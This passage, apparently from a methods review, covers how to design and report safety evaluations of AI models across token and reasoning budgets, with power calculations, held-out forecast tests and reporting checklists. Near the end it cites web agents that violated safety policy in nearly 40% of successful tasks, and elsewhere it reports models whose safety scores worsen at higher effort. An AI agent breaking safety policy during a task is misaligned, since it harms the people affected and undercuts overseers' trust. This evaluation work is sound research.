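A design with few levels can be the most precise, but it relies on good prior guesses about the curve. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, studied an S-shaped curve with four parameters. If a researcher has good guesses for its steepness and midpoint, the most precise design uses just four doses, with a quarter of the observations at each. If both guesses are wrong, that design's efficiency can drop below 30%, so it would need more than three times as many observations as the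 best design to be equally precise.

Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider therefore recommend ten levels: a control, eight doses that are each about 2.7 times the last, and the highest feasible dose. They assign 19.6% of the observations to the control and another 19.6% to the highest dose. The stated share for each of the other eight doses, 4.7%, must be an error, because the total would be only 77%. A share of 7.6% would bring the total to 100%. The design assumes a monotonic curve, so a researcher looking for a peak may need more observations in the middle.

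### More levels or more items

Suppose a tester can afford 3,000 answers, each to a different request, split equally between the levels. The true safe rate is 80% at the peak and 75% at the largest budget. The chance of detecting this fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level, called the power, is approximately

power = Φ(0.05/SE − 1.645), with SE = √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25)/n),

where n is the number of answers per level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

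| Levels | Answers per level | Standard error of the fall | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1.5 points | 95% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 85% |
| 5 | 600 | 2.4 points | 67% |
| 10 | 300 | 3.4 points | 43% |

The advantage of using fewer levels in this calculation depends on one of them being at the peak and the tester knowing which. Suppose instead that the true rates are 68%, 73%, 77%, 80% and 75% at budgets doubling from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. A study with levels at 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 misses the peak at 8,000 and can only detect the fall from 77% to 75%. Its power is 28%, compared with 67% for the five-level study. If the peak were at 4,000 tokens, the three-level study would have the advantage, so the choice depends on how much the tester already knows about the curve.

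Five levels look better when the size of the study is measured in tokens. If the model uses its full budget, testing a request at three levels takes 21,000 tokens, and testing it at five takes 31,000. With 21 million tokens, the tester can run 1,000 requests at each of three levels or 677 at each of five, and the five-level study has a power of 71%. Reaching 80% takes about 860 requests per level. Using the same requests at every level usually reduces the number needed.

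Animal researchers face the same choice between more dose groups and larger ones. *Comparative Hazard Identification by a Single Dose Lung Exposure*, a study of nanomaterials in mice, used six dose groups of three animals rather than three groups of six, to raise the chance that one of the doses would produce a response. *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments* found that curve fitting succeeded more often for data sets with more groups and fewer animals in each. Some of that success may be spurious, because bad fits are harder to detect with small groups.

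Testers can save money by using an agent's completed runs to calculate what it would have achieved under lower spending limits, as *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did for security agents. One expensive run then gives a result for every smaller limit. This works only if the agent doesn't know about the limit. Changing the effort level affects the reasoning from the start, so each level needs its own runs.

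### Holding out the highest level

A researcher can test a forecast by fitting the curve without the highest budget, predicting the rate at that budget, and comparing the prediction with the measured rate. The researcher should choose the formula and write down the prediction before looking at the measured rate.

Holding out the highest budget level would have shown that the saturating curve in the earlier worked example, which fitted well up to 4,000 tokens, greatly overestimated refusals at 16,000. The GPT-oss-120b data are too sparse for this test. Without the high-effort result, only two rates remain, and a straight line through them predicts an impossible 102%. A curve with three parameters needs four levels before its fit can be checked, and a fifth to hold out.

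Researchers who study how training affects language models already use tests like this. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) predicts the performance of search models from their size and the amount of training data. It left out each of seven data budgets in turn and predicted the missing results with an average error of 2.8%. Five of the seven budgets lie between others, so the test mostly measured interpolation.

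*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) set a harder test by fitting two formulas to training runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then predicting the results of larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a quadratic in logarithms, so testing on the larger models helped to choose between the formulas. These results concern training, where performance often changes smoothly with scale. A refusal rate that depends on a prompt, a filter or a step limit may be much harder to predict.

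The comparison also has to allow for error in both the forecast and the measured rate. If the standard errors are 3 points for the forecast and 2 for the measured rate, the two can differ by 7 points through chance alone. A forecast with a large standard error therefore passes easily. If a forecast based on data up to 8,000 tokens passes at 16,000, that supports forecasting one doubling ahead, but it is weak evidence for forecasts at a million tokens.

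### Results that changed at larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that tests with small token budgets can miss dangerous abilities. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports on hacking tests run with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average.

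The budget also affected how fast models seemed to be improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates time horizons, meaning how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

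*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with larger budgets than published evaluations typically use. The benefit of the larger budgets varied greatly between subjects.

| Test | Typical budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
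| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The size of these gains depends on the starting token limit. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software tests when the limit rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows almost no improvement because its starting limits were already large.

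McFadyen and colleagues say a curve has levelled off if, over the last doubling of tokens, it rises at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase. On a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, the last doubling can add no more than one success among the 500 attempts. Two would count as continued growth, so their plateaus are easy to misclassify.

These curves also cannot fall, because McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved once the model has submitted a right answer, even if it later submits a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates dropped on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The results show that small budgets can understate a model's capability, but the results cannot rule out a turning point in its final behaviour.

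McFadyen and colleagues also varied a different dose, the total tokens in a run, including everything the model read and wrote. They kept the reasoning allowance at 16,000 tokens per call, so their findings are about the effects of longer runs, which may differ from the effects of more reasoning before each step.

### Other models, tasks, longer runs and rarer failures

A curve that predicts a held-out budget well may still fail for another model. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) tested three search agents with increasing limits on tool use. Two got worse at large limits, while the third stayed stable. The unit of the budget can also change how models compare. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a hacking benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly under low spending limits because its tokens were expensive, but could do best when the limit was high enough.

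Results may not transfer between tasks either. *Beyond Success Rate* found that larger budgets helped agents attack computer systems but did not meaningfully help them investigate attacks. Guedes de Souza and Panisson trained a program to choose the best model for each question. Giving it the token limit helped when it was trained and tested on the same subject, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points when it was trained on mathematics and tested on science.

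Safety results can depend on which harmful requests a study uses. With 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, GPT-oss-120b's safe rate at its standard setting averaged 40% on the requests in Fu and colleagues' main experiment and 69% on requests from another collection. Raising effort from medium to high on the original requests improved the safe rate by less than this difference. In Xu and colleagues' simulated city, by contrast, raising effort from the middle level to the highest worsened the overall safety score of all eight models.

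Longer agent runs need a separate forecast because small risks can build up over steps, as they can over tokens. If a larger reasoning budget halved the risk per step but doubled the number of steps, the total risk of the run would stay about the same.

Performance in long runs may also stop following a straight line. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving, but after a certain point each doubling of the budget helped less. A straight line fitted to the results before that point, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, would have overestimated performance at larger budgets.

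Rare failures are even harder to extrapolate, because an ordinary test may contain none. Detecting an increase in harmful replies from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power would take about 18,500 answers at each budget. At 16,000 tokens per answer, the larger budget alone would use about 300 million tokens. Testing harder requests produces more failures, but reasoning may affect those failures differently from the rare ones in normal use.

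### What to report

Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, proposes replacing single scores with curves of performance against computation, and changing companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-budget use. For a safety curve, readers also need enough detail to judge its shape. A report should disclose:

- the model version, the provider and the dates of testing
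- how the researcher set the budget, including any change in the prompt
- the requested budget and the distribution of tokens used at each level
- every level tested, including any that the researcher added or dropped after seeing results
- the limits on total tokens, turns, time and cost, as AISI recommends
- the share of unfinished replies at each level and how the researcher scored them
- the number of items, the answers per item and intervals that allow for repeated answers
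- over-refusal or task completion alongside the main safety measure
- the formulas fitted, with separate predictions from each and the result of any held-out test

For agents, the researcher should also publish or analyse logs of individual actions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study in which web agents violated the safety policy in nearly 40% of successful tasks. Success rates alone would not have shown these violations.

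*BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing how agents store information, recommends tying every claim to a task, a model, a budget and an estimate of uncertainty. A claim that meets this standard might give the change in the safe rate between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens for one model on one set of requests, with an uncertainty interval, whereas "more reasoning makes the model safer" is too vague.

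A claim that two budgets are equally safe needs its own test, since a non-significant difference may, as with the NOAEL, only reflect a small study. *BudgetBench* recommends choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance. If that limit is 3 points and the safe rates are near 80%, 600 separate requests per budget give a 90% interval that extends about 3.8 points either side of the measured difference. This is too wide to show equivalence even if the measured rates are identical. Showing equivalence would take more than 960 requests per budget.
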